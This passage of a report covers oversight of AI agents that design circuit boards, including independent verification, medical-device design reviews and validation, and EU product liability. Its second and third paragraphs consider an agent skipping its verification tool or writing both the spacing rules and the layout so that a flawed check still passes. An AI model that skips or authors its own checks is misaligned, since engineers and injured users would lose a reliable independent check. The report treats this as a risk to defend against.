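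Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, scored automotive C code with simple pattern checkers based on coding rules. They found that model-generated code scored better than the engineers' own production code, and they attribute this to how the checkers score code rather than to better code. Similarly, an agent's motor board could have fewer rule violations than an engineer's but contain a more dangerous fault.

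Their assistant also lets developers run its verification tool themselves, because a check that the agent can skip is not reliable. In a two-week trial, nine developers reported using this tool most. For the check on the compressor board to be independent, an engineer must write the spacing rules from the voltage and the applicable safety standard. If the agent wrote both the rules and the layout, one misunderstanding could make both wrong, and the check would still pass.

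Full verification may take so long that the agent saves little time, which is a reason to use agents first for parts of a board that are easy to verify. Engineers could route the high-voltage side themselves and have the agent route the 12-volt control signals, while still checking that none of the agent's copper crosses into the high-voltage side.

Guidance for AI tools is only beginning to appear. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI that helps design safety-related functions, but as a technical report it only describes risks and methods. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, which will set requirements for using AI to design such functions. According to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), the draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until the new documents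 are final, a team has to justify its approach under the existing standards.

### Design reviews and records for medical devices

ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, requires planned reviews at suitable stages of design, however reliable the design tool is. Participants must include representatives of the functions concerned with the stage under review, as well as other specialists. The records must identify the design, the participants, the date, the results and any necessary actions. An agent can prepare the documents, but a list of its own checks does not replace the review.

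The standard also covers the software a company uses in its quality system. *White Paper on Software Tool Validation* (2023) quotes clause 4.1.6, which requires validation before first use and, "as appropriate", after changes to the software or its application. An agent that produces design records arguably falls under this clause. If it does, the company would at least have to document its decision on whether to repeat the validation for each new model version.

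How much validation an agent needs depends on the risk. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends a risk-based approach to software used in production or the quality system. An agent that formats a parts list needs less evidence than one that routes the board of an infusion pump, where a fault could deliver the wrong dose. For the pump, the validation should include designs with planted faults, to test whether the company's checks would catch the agent's mistakes.

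### Who is liable when a board injures someone

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new liability rules for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless. The rules cover injuries, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes.

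A company cannot avoid liability by saying that an agent designed the board. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product or has it designed. If the compressor board starts a fire that injures the car's owner, the car maker may be liable for the car and the board's maker for a defective component. A contract cannot limit either company's liability to the injured person.

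The factory that fabricated the board may have a defence that its customer lacks. A component manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the product containing the component or from the product maker's instructions. This is another reason not to treat a factory's acceptance of the files as approval of the design.

It is less clear whether the company that supplies the AI model would be liable. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers of software. But a component has to be integrated into the product or interconnected with it, and an agent that only designed the board is neither. An injured person might argue that the agent was a defective product, but would have to show that its defect caused the injury. The board's maker should therefore not count on recovering its costs from the AI provider, especially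 if their contract limits the provider's liability.

The directive also covers "digital manufacturing files", which contain the information that machines need to produce a physical item. Gerber and drill files appear to fit this definition. A design company that sells a release package could therefore count as a manufacturer under the directive even if it never makes a board.

The outcome of such a case can depend on records. If the injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the maker may rebut this. The court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the damage if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the presumed fact is likely.

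The maker of the compressor board would want to be able to show the spacing calculation, the insulation test and the signed reviews for the exact version it sold. The audit log can show which model drew a trace, but it does not prove the trace was safe. The right to compensation generally expires after ten years, so the company should keep these records, and the software needed to open them, for at least that long.

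A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on whether the defect was discoverable, not on whether the maker or its agent had detected it, so it would not excuse a spacing fault that an engineer could have found by measuring it.

It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight. Its oversight requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, and designing a board for a dangerous use does not automatically put an agent in that category. A company should get legal advice on its particular tool before assuming that the act requires its review process or exempts the tool.
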